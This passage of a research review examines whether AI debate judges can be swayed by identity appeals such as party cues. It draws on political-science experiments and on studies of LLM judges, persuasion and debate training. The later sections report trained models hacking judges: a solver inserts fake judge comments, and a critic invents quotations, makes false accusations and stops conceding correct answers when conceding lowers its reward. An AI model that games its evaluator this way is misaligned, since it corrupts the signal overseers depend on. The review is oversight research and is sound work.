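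Later findings conflict on whether explicit racial appeals work. Brown University (2019) describes an experiment by Wetts and Willer in which implicit appeals, but not explicit ones, increased the influence of racial resentment on white people's views of welfare. Unexpectedly, the effect was largest among a group of self-identified liberals. Anspach (2021), in *Trumping the Equality Norm*, found that both implicit and explicit messages interacted with racial resentment to increase negative stereotyping. On that evidence, the norm that once made voters recoil from open racism has weakened, which would also weaken any attempt to expose an appeal that relies on that norm.

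### Accusing the attacker or explaining the facts

Tokeshi and Mendelberg ran two survey experiments on what an attacked candidate should say. The main one, in 2013, had 766 white Americans read a news story about a fictitious Senate primary in their own party. A rival attacked one candidate, Michael Wells, for pardoning David Jones, a former congressman with eight felony convictions, including one for an assault that put a police officer in hospital. The story included a picture from the rival's advertisement showing Wells in a suit next to Jones's mug shot. The researchers varied whether each man was Black or white, using faces made from the same base photograph so that little else differed.

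Participants rated both candidates, read one of six follow-up stories, and rated them again. In one story, Wells called the advertisement "an attempt to stir up racial fears". In another, he made the same complaint without mentioning race. In a third, he justified the pardon by saying that the trial judge had recommended it and a bipartisan parole board had unanimously voted for it. A fourth combined this justification with the accusation about race. In the fifth, he changed the subject to the economy. The sixth was an unrelated story about YouTube, which represented no response from Wells.

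The table shows which replies clearly raised Wells's rating relative to his rival's. The researchers made 103 comparisons, so they set the significance threshold at 0.01 instead of the usual 0.05.

| Reply | White candidate, Black criminal | Black candidate, Black criminal | Black candidate, white criminal | White candidate, white criminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the attack racial | Yes | No | No | Not tested |
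| Calls it divisive, without mentioning race | No | No | No | No |
| Justifies the pardon | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Justifies it and calls the attack racial | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Changes the subject | Yes | No | No | No |
| Says nothing | No | No | No | No |

Calling the attack racial worked for a white candidate pictured with a Black criminal, the case Mendelberg's theory was built around, but had no clear effect for a Black candidate. To explain this, Tokeshi and Mendelberg checked whether participants thought a Black candidate who made the charge was less competent or more liberal than a white one who did, but they found no significant differences and left the reason open. The justification was more reliable. Its estimated effect was positive even in the one case where it wasn't statistically significant, a Black candidate pictured with a Black criminal.

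An earlier version of the experiment, with 670 white participants and a general election without party labels, gave less support for exposure. Calling the attack racial did not clearly help the candidate in any of the four cases, even the one with a white candidate and a Black criminal, while the justification helped in all four.

Tokeshi (2020) ran two more survey experiments on this question in *Rebuttals as deracializing strategies for African American and white candidates*. Criticising the attack as racial again restored support for white candidates but not for African American ones. White and African American candidates did equally well when they gave a credible justification, whether or not they also criticised the attack as racial.

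These results are weaker evidence for exposure than they first appear. Where the racial charge worked, Tokeshi and Mendelberg could not distinguish its effect from that of changing the subject. A candidate can apparently recover some support by saying something else that voters like, without making them discount the appeal. The justification also worked when both men were white and there was no racial cue to remove. It answered the criticism that the pardon was reckless, so it may have won the candidate support while the racial cue kept its effect. In a debate, that would be closer to offsetting the appeal than to getting the audience to decide on the merits.

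The studies measured support for a candidate, which has no correct value. In a debate about whether poorer residents gained, the equivalent of the justification would be the bus times and fares. If A answers B's remark about the council vote with those figures instead of only complaining about it, the judge at least gets relevant evidence, even if the remark still influences her.

### When the accusation divides the audience

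Whether exposure works may also depend on who hears it. In *The Effectiveness of a Racialized Counterstrategy*, Banks and Hicks (2019) studied the 2016 presidential election. Participants read about a politician, whose party and race varied, calling an implicit racial appeal by Donald Trump racist. If naming an appeal deactivates racial attitudes, the accusation should have reduced Trump's support among racially conservative whites, the people the appeal was most likely to reach. Instead, it lowered his ratings among racially liberal whites. The result held in two replications and after accounting for partisanship and attentiveness.

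The accusation moved the liberals in the direction their racial views already pointed. They may have missed the appeal until somebody named it and then discounted it, as the protective argument predicts. But the accusation may also have worked as an identity appeal itself, by showing people who think of themselves as opposed to racism which candidate was on the other side. Verdicts alone can't distinguish these explanations. A researcher would have to check whether the liberals' judgements came to depend more on evidence after the accusation, or only moved further from Trump.

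The attacker can also respond by accusing the opponent of making an identity appeal. In 2008 Barack Obama said that John McCain's advertisement was meant to scare voters by suggesting that Obama did not look like earlier presidents. McCain's spokesman replied that Obama had "played the race card" and called this divisive and shameful. Stout (2019), in *Black candidates know they have to be careful in talking about race*, expected that it would probably backfire when Black candidates say they are being treated unfairly because of race.

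The same exchange could happen over the congestion charge. A says, "My opponent is appealing to your loyalty as a conservative instead of showing you any figures." B replies, "You see what they think of people like you. They believe you can't look at a council vote without losing your head." A's accusation was accurate, but it gave B material for a stronger appeal than its first one. If B has the last turn, A cannot repair the damage.

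How A words the exposure probably matters. Saying "That vote shows who dislikes the charge, but not whether the buses ran faster" criticises an inference. Saying "My opponent is manipulating you" also implies that the judge is open to manipulation. None of the campaign experiments compared two accusations that differed only in this way, so it is a guess that the milder wording would provoke less.

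### From campaigns to AI debates

Mendelberg's mechanism needs a norm that the listener accepts and the appeal violates. Many white Americans would not want to find racial prejudice in their own judgement, but plenty of people are proud of their party loyalty. If A tells the suburban conservative that B is appealing to her as a conservative, she may see nothing wrong with that, and on the value question she may be partly right. The norm would have to come from the judge's instructions, such as Irving and colleagues' rule about punishing misleading behaviour, and she would have to accept it as a reason to distrust an appeal she likes.

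Exposure should therefore work best with judges who already consider group loyalty irrelevant to the question but failed to notice the appeal. There may be many such judges, since Liu and colleagues' results suggest that many people miss much plainer tactics than a party cue. Exposure should work worst with the judges who most need protecting, those whom the appeal suits and who do not mind it, if they behave like the racially conservative voters in Banks and Hicks's study. On a mixed panel, exposing B's appeal could win over the urban progressive, whom B was not addressing, and leave the suburban conservative's view unchanged.

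Exposing an identity appeal may work better in AI debates than in campaign experiments. Opinions about Trump in 2016 were probably much firmer than most people's opinions about bus times. Tokeshi and Mendelberg note that factual information tends to change minds on little-known matters, such as foreign aid, and often fails on issues where people hold firm views, such as immigration. Unlike a voter, a judge has to work out which answer is right, and experimenters can pay her for accuracy. A campaign experiment usually tests one reply that the researchers wrote in advance, whereas a trained debater can learn from many verdicts which reply works with which judge. But the debater making the appeals would learn just as much about which ones survive exposure, so training alone does not settle which side gains.

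The speaker's race mattered a great deal in the experiments. An AI debater has no race, but the judge may still place it in a group based on the answer it defends. If she sees congestion charges as a progressive cause, she may hear A's complaint about B's appeal as one more progressive telling conservatives how to think, even though both debaters are copies of one model. Experimenters could test this by varying which side makes a given accusation and comparing how far it moves similar judges.

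The campaign studies also stopped after one attack and one reply. An AI debate can run for several more turns, so B can answer A's charge and A can respond. In Tokeshi and Mendelberg's most dependable result, adding the racial charge to a justification helped in all three cases where they tried it, while the charge alone helped in only one. A's safest reply to the council vote is therefore probably to say in one sentence that the vote is not evidence about poorer residents, and to spend the rest of the turn on the fares and bus times.

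## What happens when people hear competing political messages

Debater A could also respond with a rival message without mentioning the council vote, as campaigns usually do. One side says a charge clears the streets, the other says it hurts small shops, and neither comments on the other's tactics. Political scientists have run many experiments on what people think after hearing both sides.

Most of these experiments use frames. A frame presents an issue by stressing one consideration among several, and a framing effect occurs when this emphasis leads people to base their opinion on that consideration. *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus, 2012) recounts a well-known example in which a hate group wants to hold a rally. Listeners tend to support the group's right to hold it if a speaker describes the rally as a matter of free speech,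 but tend to oppose it if the speaker talks about public safety instead.

A frame stresses one consideration, and it can do so without appealing to identity. "The charge cuts traffic" and "the charge keeps customers away from shops" each give a reason that both a progressive and a conservative could weigh. "The downtown activists are coming for your car next" is also a frame, since it stresses the threat to drivers, but it relies on the judge's dislike of a group.

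### When opposing frames cancel

Early framing research usually gave each participant a frame from only one side. In 2007 the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman published two experiments, with adults and college students as participants, that varied the quality and number of frames people heard. One experiment was about a plan to manage urban growth, and the other was about whether to let an extremist group hold a rally.

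A frame is strong if people find it compelling, which researchers usually test beforehand by asking a separate group to rate several frames for effectiveness. For an urban growth plan, the strong frame in favour was that it would preserve open space, and the strong frame against was its economic cost. The weak frame in favour was that it would build stronger communities, and the weak frame against was that ordinary voters lacked the competence to decide the issue. Some participants received a single frame, either once or repeatedly, and others received frames from both sides, in equal or unequal numbers and of equal or unequal strength. A control group received none.

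Two opposing frames of equal strength tended to cancel, leaving average opinion close to what it was without any frame. When a strong frame met a weak one, opinion moved towards the strong one. How often a frame was repeated mattered much less than its quality. Chong and Druckman concluded that competition changes the influence of framing but does not eliminate it.

Druckman found the same pattern in 2010, when he asked people about a proposal for a publicly funded casino. His strong frames were economic benefits and social costs, and his weak ones were entertainment and moral objections. A single exposure to the economic frame moved opinion by 41%, even when participants also heard the moral objection several times.

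These results suggest that using identity appeals more often would have a different effect from using stronger ones. If a party cue is weak with a particular judge, debater B may gain nothing by mentioning the council vote in every turn, and would do better to find a more compelling appeal. Both debaters would probably learn to do this, because training rewards whatever wins. They might then both arrive at strong appeals, which the experiments suggest would cancel out. But one side may have better material. If suburban drivers find "they are coming for your car" compelling and A has no appeal to match it, the competition is unbalanced and B gains.

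Druckman and colleagues warn that a strong frame is one people perceive as effective, and that following strong frames need not lead to better opinions. A table of bus times could easily be rated weaker than a remark about losing one's car. So when a strong frame defeats a weak one, the judge has not necessarily responded to the better argument.

Researchers in these experiments measure net cancellation by comparing the opinions of people who heard both frames with those of people who heard neither. A question such as whether a town should have a casino has no correct answer to compare against, so the experiments can show that two messages offset each other, but not whether people judged the issue on its merits.

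### What people fall back on

In experiments published in 2004, Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault found that people who heard only one frame tended to follow it, even if it led them away from their usual principles. People who heard opposing frames together took positions that matched their own values more closely. When the question is whether to allow a rally, for example, someone who cares most about public order will tend to oppose it after hearing both arguments, and someone who cares most about free expression will tend to support it. Sniderman and Theriault concluded that open debate helps citizens work out which side fits what they already believe.

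The consequence for judges is less encouraging, because frames that cancel return them to their original disagreement. The model's urban progressive and suburban conservative start 65% and 35% confident that the charge left poorer residents better off. If a frame about cleaner air is worth 1 on the scale of L to both of them, hearing only that frame raises the progressive to 83% and the conservative to 60%, so both now favour A's answer. If they also hear an equally strong opposing frame about the cost of driving, they return to 65% and 35%.

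A balanced exchange of this kind is neutral only in that neither debater gains from it. The verdict still depends on the judge's prior lean, so B wins before a conservative judge and A wins before a progressive one. That may be acceptable for the question of whether to keep the charge, which depends partly on values. It is a poor result for the factual question of whether the buses ran faster. The judge can't answer that from her values, so a debate that leaves her relying on them hasn't helped her.

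Competing messages may also fail to return people to their original views. Bechtel and colleagues (2015), in *Reality Bites*, ran a survey experiment during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration policy, whereas many laboratory studies use little-known topics. Voters responded to frames and party cues by reinforcing their existing partisan attachments, whichever way the frames and cues pointed. A message meant to pull a voter towards the other side could apparently push her further towards her own. If judges react like this, a debate between two skilled framers would widen the gap between progressive and conservative ones, even though neither debater did better overall.

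People with very strong opinions may not change their views at all. Druckman and colleagues allow for this by predicting that opinion, if it moves, will move toward the stronger of two frames. If nobody's view changes after hearing two opposing frames, the frames may have cancelled out, or neither may have had any effect. Researchers can separate these cases by showing each frame alone to other participants, as Chong and Druckman did in their one-sided conditions.

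Across the wider literature, competition weakens framing considerably. Amsalem and Zoizner, in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on political framing. On average, frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, but the effects were small in studies where frames competed. That smaller average includes both evenly matched frames, which should have little effect, and mismatched ones, which may have a larger one. It supports the view that a second speaker usually reduces the first one's influence, but a debater with a much more compelling appeal than the other could still have a large effect.

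### When the messages arrive apart

In all these cases people hear the two sides at about the same time. In 2010 Chong and Druckman reported two experiments in which the messages could arrive days or weeks apart. One was about the Patriot Act, an American anti-terrorism law, and the other was about urban growth. Competing messages that arrived together neutralised each other, as before. When they arrived at different times, most people gave more weight to the most recent message, because the effect of the earlier one had faded.

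In the model, suppose a council member with no prior lean reads A's case in March and B's in June. Each case is worth 1 when she reads it, but half the effect of A's has faded by June. L is then 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so she picks A's answer 38% of the time, compared with 50% if she had read both cases on one afternoon.

Participants who updated their judgement as each message arrived had more stable opinions and gave more weight to earlier messages. Chong and Druckman encouraged some participants to do this by asking them, after each message, how much it had raised or lowered their support. Participants who had no reason to form a running judgement had to rely later on what they remembered, which was mostly the latest message.

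A judge in an AI debate usually reads the whole exchange in one sitting, so early arguments have little time to fade. The judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment read both sides together and were, if anything, more likely to side with the first speaker. Many debate experiments also ask the judge for her probability after each round, much as Irving and colleagues proposed. If these ratings work like Chong and Druckman's instructions, they could make her hold on to her first impression. An appeal to her loyalties in the opening turn might then do more harm than the same appeal at the end. An experiment could check this by asking only half the judges for ratings during the debate.

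In *Counter-Framing Effects*, Chong and Druckman asked when and how often a side should reply to an opponent's frame. In another experiment over time, they found that the best strategy depends on the audience. People who are motivated to form strong opinions when they hear an initial frame tend to defend those opinions against a counter-frame, at least under some conditions. So if B's appeal has already led the suburban conservative judge to a firm view, a good reply from A may not be enough, because the judge is prepared to argue back. Replying quickly looks safer, which favours debate formats with short turns over those with one long speech per side.

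### When a party's name comes with the message

In most framing experiments, the frames had no source or came from a news organisation. In politics, they usually come from parties, and the listener knows which one. Druckman and colleagues point out that few framing studies had accounted for this. In one study they review, party members tended to follow when their party switched to a new frame, though the members also consulted their own values. In another, party frames had more influence on issues where the parties disagreed.

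A party cue tells people where a party stands, and can accompany any argument. John Bullock compared cues with policy information in 2011 and found that both had an effect. Partisans generally responded to substantial policy information at least as much as to their party's position, and sometimes much more. This is reassuring for debate because it suggests that a judge who hears both won't necessarily ignore the policy information. But Bullock did not vary how strong the arguments were or how far apart the parties stood.

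Druckman and colleagues ran two survey experiments, one on drilling for oil and gas and the other on immigration, in which participants saw competing arguments about the issue. They wanted to compare the opinions people form when the parties are polarised with those they form when the parties are less divided. They considered the parties polarised when they were far apart ideologically and each was united internally.

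Druckman and colleagues based their predictions on partisan motivated reasoning, which is much like identity-protective cognition with a party as the group. People look for information that confirms what they believe, rate evidence they like as stronger, and spend more effort arguing against evidence they dislike. A Democrat might judge a stimulus plan more effective if Democrats proposed it than if Republicans did. The researchers expected partisans to rate their own party's frame as more effective and to move towards it, whether it was strong or weak. They also expected polarisation to strengthen this effect, because clear differences between the parties leave people less ambivalent about which side they are on.

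Both experiments supported the argument about polarisation. In a polarised setting, people relied more on party endorsements and less on the substance of the arguments, yet they were more confident in the resulting opinions. Strong arguments therefore have less influence when the parties are visibly divided, which is when a judge might want them most.

The rise in confidence is a particular problem for supervising AI. A council that reads a verdict on the congestion charge may assume that a confident judge is better informed than a hesitant one. If B's party cues made the judge confident, her confidence would reflect the effect of those cues rather than the evidence.

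If debater A says "Every conservative on the council voted against this charge", a conservative judge learns that her party is united. If B adds that every progressive voted for it, she also learns that the council is polarised on the question, which is the condition that weakened the effect of arguments in Druckman and colleagues' experiments. If B instead said that conservative mayors elsewhere had introduced similar charges, the judge might respond less to the vote, because her party's position would look less clear. B could make this reply using only true, checkable facts, though nobody has tried it in an AI debate.

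Two explanations of how a party cue works lead to different expectations about whether pointing it out can help. People may follow the cue as a shortcut, without attending to the content, or it may be an anchor that shapes how they interpret the content. Druckman and colleagues favour the anchor but acknowledge that their results do not exclude the shortcut. If B's mention of the vote is a shortcut, A can tell the judge that the vote is not evidence about buses, and she can turn to the figures. If it is an anchor, she may accept A's point and still interpret the figures as a conservative who knows which answer her side prefers. Druckman and colleagues measured participants' ratings of the frames and their opinions at the same time, so they could not test whether a changed view of the arguments changed the opinions.

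The effect is not inevitable. People who strongly want to be accurate tend to focus on substance regardless of their party, and weak or ambivalent partisans respond more to content than strong ones do. Experimenters could pay judges for correct answers and also choose judges with mixed loyalties. Good intentions may not be enough, however. Druckman and colleagues quote the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who urged their participants to treat arguments even-handedly and concluded that "they found it impossible to be fair-minded".

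### Why two party cues do not cancel

Two opposing frames can cancel within one person because both appeal to things she already cares about. The suburban conservative wants both clean air and affordable driving. A frame about air pulls her towards A's answer, and a frame about costs pulls her towards B's. If the pulls are equal, her opinion doesn't change.

Which way a party cue moves people depends on who hears it. A conservative who learns that conservatives oppose the charge moves towards B. Learning that progressives support it doesn't move her back towards A, because both cues point her to the same answer. If she wants to be unlike progressives, the second cue moves her further towards B.

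Suppose the conservative vote shifts her by −1 on the scale of L and the progressive vote by −0.5. These numbers are invented, like the others in the model. She starts at −0.6, so both cues together move her to −2.1, and she picks A's answer 11% of the time instead of 35%. The signs are reversed for the progressive, who goes from 65% to 89%. Their average stays at 50%, as it did for the panel that split along group lines, but each judge is now much further from 50% than before anyone spoke.

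Unlike a party, a debater doesn't have to speak for one group, so A can claim to belong to the judge's own group instead of speaking for the progressives, as when it says "We conservatives believe that people should pay for what they use." Both debaters are then telling the judge what people like her think, and their opposing appeals could cancel if she finds them equally believable. But B's appeal is more believable, because B can cite an actual vote while A can only assert a principle and a false "we". A would have a better chance if it cited the conservative mayors, if they exist.

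Whether identity appeals offset each other in one judge therefore depends largely on which group they refer to. If both debaters claim the support of her own group, the claims might balance, or leave her unsure what her group thinks and so more attentive to the evidence. If one debater says her group supports its answer and the other says her group's opponents support the rival answer, both claims are likely to push her toward the first answer. A debater who sees that the judge is conservative therefore has reason not to tell her that progressives like its answer, even if that is true and is the best-known argument for that answer.

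### When the judge is a language model

Judges in AI debates are often language models, which have no party membership but can still be easy to persuade. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested models as judges of legal disputes. They start from the premise that a judge has to be open to argument, because a hearing means little if nothing said there can change the decision. But a judge who sides with whoever argues best is deciding on the advocates' skill instead of the merits of the case.

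Suttle and Lillis wanted cases with good arguments on both sides, so they chose 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented. Five came from the United States, five from England and Wales, and five from Ireland. A summary of each case set out the facts and each side's main legal arguments. Several language models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of varying quality for both sides. Other models then read a selection of these arguments and decided the case.

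These cases have no agreed right answer, so the researchers could not count correct verdicts, as debate experiments usually do. Instead, they measured how a model's decisions changed with the quality of the advocates. In a made-up example, a model favours the claimant in 70% of trials when the claimant has the better advocate and in 40% when the other side does. The law and facts are the same in both, so the 30-point difference comes from the advocacy.

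They also ran parallel trials in which a single advocate tried to persuade the model, which is close to consultancy. They concluded that hearing opposing advocates changes what the task demands of a model and how persuadable it appears. A model that resists one persuasive speaker in testing may therefore not resist to the same degree when two speakers disagree. Most earlier research on persuading language models used one persuader, so its results may not carry over to debate either.

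When both debaters are copies of one model, neither is more skilled, so a judge who responds only to skill would look impartial. Suttle and Lillis's method of varying the advocates reveals this weakness. Researchers could use it for identity appeals by pairing a debater that is good at them with one that is not, then having them swap answers. If the same debater wins both times, the judge has been responding to the appeals.

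Suttle and Lillis's legal questions had no connection with the judge's group, so their experiments do not show how a model treats a party cue. Models seem to know more American law than Irish law, probably because their training data contain more of it. Suttle and Lillis suggested that a model might therefore be harder to persuade about American cases, where it can rely on its own knowledge, and that its decisions might depend more on the advocates in less familiar legal systems. Similarly, a model judging the congestion-charge debate without ever having seen the city's bus data might depend more on the debaters.

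## Whether competition makes debaters use more identity appeals

Training may teach debaters to make more identity appeals over time. The argument for this has four steps:

1. A debater's reward depends only on the verdict.
2. Identity appeals sometimes win verdicts.
3. Training strengthens whatever wins.
4. The opponent trains on the same verdicts, so it learns to make appeals as well.

Steps 1 and 3 follow from the way debate and reinforcement learning work. Step 2 is a claim about judges, and the argument holds only if appeals win more verdicts than the evidence they displace, which is the stronger condition from the small model. Step 4 explains why neither debater would stop if the other continued, but appeals could spread without that step. The first three steps also apply to a consultant that trains on a judge's verdicts without an opponent.

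Training can spread a tactic that has only a slight advantage. Suppose a tenth of debater B's drafts mention the council vote, and these win 60% of the time while B's other drafts win 50%. If each round of training makes B's new drafts resemble the previous round's winners, the share that mentions the vote rises to 12% after one round, 41% after ten and 81% after twenty. If the drafts with the vote won only 45% of the time, their share would fall below 4% after ten rounds. These numbers are invented, but they show that whether training spreads or eliminates a tactic can depend on a difference in win rates, which only experiments can measure.

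### Retaliation and selection

Identity appeals can increase within a single debate or over the course of training. Within a debate, one debater may retaliate against the other. For example, B mentions the council vote, and A replies with "we conservatives" because B brought up conservatives. Over the course of training, learning from verdicts can favor appeals, so that later versions of both debaters make them from the opening turn, whatever the other side does.

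A transcript of two trained debaters trading appeals could result from either retaliation or selection. To detect retaliation, experimenters could give one debater two copies of a transcript that differ only in whether the opponent has just made an appeal, and compare its replies. To detect selection, they could save versions of a debater at several points in training and have each one debate the same opponent. Debates between models not trained to debate can't distinguish the two processes, because their tactics come from the underlying model's existing tendencies.

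The remedies differ too. Hiding the debaters' turns from each other would prevent retaliation, but verdicts would still select for identity appeals. It would also keep the debaters from exposing each other's appeals.

### Populist speeches for simulated voters

The clearest evidence of selection comes from an experiment on election speeches. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated customers, social media users and voters. In the election task, a model read a US congressional candidate's biography and wrote two versions of a one-paragraph speech. It was instructed to make the speech as compelling as possible while staying faithful to the biography. Twenty simulated voters, all played by GPT-4o mini with different personas, then chose between the two versions.

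El and Zou trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model on the speech that most voters preferred and discarded the other. In text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what the voters thought of both speeches.

Another model, GPT-4o, then checked whether each speech used charged populist language, such as "take back" or "the system is broken". It agreed with human labels on 18 of 20 speeches. El and Zou measured the gain in votes by matching each trained model against its untrained version and calculating how far the trained model's share of wins rose above 50%.

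| Model and training method | Populist speeches before | Populist speeches after | Gain in votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 26.7% | 30.0% | 2.4 points |
| Qwen, text feedback | 26.7% | 29.9% | 3.0 points |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 23.0% | 24.5% | 4.2 points |
| Llama, text feedback | 23.0% | 25.0% | 4.9 points |

The paper's abstract reports a 4.9% gain in votes alongside a 12.5% rise in populist rhetoric, but the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen. Qwen's rise is relative and equals 3.3 percentage points. The model with the larger rise in populism had the smaller gain in votes, so the trained models probably won many of their extra votes by other means.

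If the trained Qwen model simply reproduced the mix of winning speeches, the rise in the populist share from 26.7% to 30.0% would mean, as a rough estimate, that populist speeches won 56% of their contests and the others 48%. El and Zou trained for only one pass through the data, so their results do not show whether the share would have kept rising with more training.

Some of the new language was clearly an identity appeal. For one candidate, the untrained model wrote of a "defender of our Constitution", and the trained versions wrote of "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". But phrases such as "the system is broken", which name no group that a voter might belong to or dislike, also counted as populist, so the percentages are only a rough guide to identity appeals.

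The voters were told that two candidates were running, but both speeches were based on the same candidate's biography. Neither speech answered the other, so there was no opponent to retaliate or expose a populist phrase. The experiment therefore covers only one part of a debate, the audience's choice between two messages.

Results from simulated voters also may not hold for real ones. Some of the personas were film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. In a second version, El and Zou described each voter only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city or the country. Populism rose by a relative 19% on average with these voters, compared with 10% with the first group. The second group had no stated party, so the models could improve their results with populist language even without a partisan target. El and Zou tested only the sales pitches on real people,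 who preferred the trained model's version in 56% of 925 choices.

### When the opponent can answer back

In a debate, the second speaker can attack the first one's message as well as compete with it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether such attacks reduce judge hacking. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI model replaces the human raters of RLHF. A model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved maths problems, and another copy of it criticised each solution. A weaker model then voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the rest.

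When Kenton and colleagues trained the solver without a critic, it quickly learned to fool the judge by inserting fake comments from the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued.

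However, the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials, its criticisms grew longer until it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer text. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic to between 50 and 150 words, and they think debate training without such restrictions probably leads to judge hacking by default.

They also instructed the critic to act as an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded anything, because conceding lowered its reward. An instruction not to appeal to the judge's loyalties would probably fail in the same way if such appeals won verdicts.

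The closest result to escalation came when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic began to invent quotations, falsely accuse the solver of misreading the question, and put its claims in capitals. When the solver could reply, it also used capitals and bold type and made accusations against the critic. The solver might have been retaliating, or it might have learned in training that heated replies win, and the experiment didn't separate the two. Even so, the judge was more reliable when it read the heated reply than when the debate ended with the criticism.

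Kenton and colleagues also tested a design like El and Zou's election. The judge chose the better of two solutions to a problem, but neither solver could criticise the other. In training, solvers learned to exploit this judge faster than one that saw a single solution. The test was preliminary and concerned maths, but it suggests that the form of competition matters. When two messages ignore each other, competition rewards whatever the audience likes, whereas a critic can make a pleasing falsehood less likely to win.

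Other experiments give this idea mixed support. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, imitated training by generating up to 20 answers and keeping the one the judge rated best. Without a critic, choosing from more answers produced more wins but fewer correct answers. Adding a critic removed the effect, though the test covered only ten programming questions. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on maths problems that their model could already mostly solve. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

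An earlier study raises doubts about how much debaters' replies to each other help the judge. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters against copies of themselves on questions about long texts. Judges were 4 percentage points more accurate after debates between the trained models than after debates between the models they started from. Training consultants produced no such gain. But judges did nearly as well when two models argued opposite sides without seeing each other's arguments. Either the debaters were not refuting each other or the judge gained little from the refutations. If a trained debater's replies add so little, its attempts to expose an identity appeal might not add much either.

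### How much depends on the judge

Training can amplify only weaknesses that the judge has. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found that training models with judges that had no answer key made the models more persuasive but not more accurate. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) compared how quickly models learn to exploit different judges. Wang trained two small models on school maths problems, with a fixed judge and no opponent. Approval rose in all 11 model-judge pairings for which Wang recorded it, but accuracy on new problems never rose by more than about 4 percentage points.

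Stronger judges were harder to fool. Wang estimated the share of wrong answers that a judge would have rejected at first but came to accept. When the smaller model trained against three judges from the Qwen family, this share reached about 98% for the smallest judge, 82% for the middle one and 37% for the largest. The smallest judge was half fooled after about 19 training steps, and the largest after about 190. Size alone didn't guarantee resistance, since similarly sized judges from other families did much worse than the largest Qwen judge. With only 12 pairings, Wang could not determine whether the judge's own ability matters more than the gap in ability between the judge and the model in training.

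If identity appeals work the same way, how much they escalate will depend heavily on the judge. Training would do little to strengthen party cues that rarely change the judge's verdict, but it would repeatedly reward cues that often do, even if the debaters began with hardly any appeals.

Neither Kenton and colleagues nor Wang measured identity appeals, and Kenton and colleagues mention none in their account of Wells and colleagues' results. All three teams used maths, which gives a debater little reason to mention the judge's group, and the judges were language models. They recorded tactics such as false quotations, needless length and fluent wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues warn that on subjective questions a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive or flattering arguments from sound ones.

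### Whether appeals win more than facts

Evidence about persuasion weakens step 2 of the escalation argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in about 19,000 text conversations. In the first three experiments, each participant discussed one of ten British policy proposals with a single persuader and rated their agreement with it before and after. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite competitive debaters.

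Compared with a chat about a non-political subject, the elite debaters moved opinion 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers had told the AI systems to persuade by providing information, because earlier research had found that strategy most effective.

In 71% of the conversations with human persuaders, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values, or open questions and careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than those that relied mainly on facts. Many of the persuaders were competing for prizes of up to £1,000, so they had a strong incentive to use whatever worked. If appeals to values were much more effective than facts, the conversations that relied less on facts would probably have been more persuasive.

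The comparison is limited because the persuaders chose their own strategies, so those who told stories may have differed in other ways from those who relied on facts. The figure also comes from their own reports and combines several approaches. An appeal to values such as fairness need not mention any group.

AI's advantage came largely from volume. The elite debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and message length, its 4.1-point lead over elite debaters who had practised against it fell to zero, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far they moved opinion.

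The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor, at 75%, and listeners could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Training that rewards persuasion might therefore teach debaters to make more claims, whether or not they are true. Identity appeals can be claims too. For example, "Every conservative on the council voted against this charge" is checkable, so it would count as a claim just as a statement about bus times would.

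A debate differs from these conversations in ways that could help or hurt. An opponent can challenge false claims, and word limits stop either side from winning by volume. But word limits also give debaters more reason to choose whichever short message sways the judge most, and that could be a party cue.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) scored an AI persuader's messages for logic, emotion and appeals to authority. In conversations with 32 people, beliefs changed less when the AI appealed to authority more, while logic and emotion had no clear relationship with belief change. An analysis of 750 earlier dialogues found the same pattern. However, when the researchers grouped participants by how their beliefs moved during the conversation, those who had heard more emotional messages were more likely to be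 in the group that shifted most. These results are correlations, and the AI chose its own style, perhaps in response to the listener.

Neither study varied whether a message mentioned the listener's own group. Averaging over conservatives and progressives can also hide the effect of an identity appeal, and a debater trained against mostly suburban conservative judges could still learn to use that appeal.

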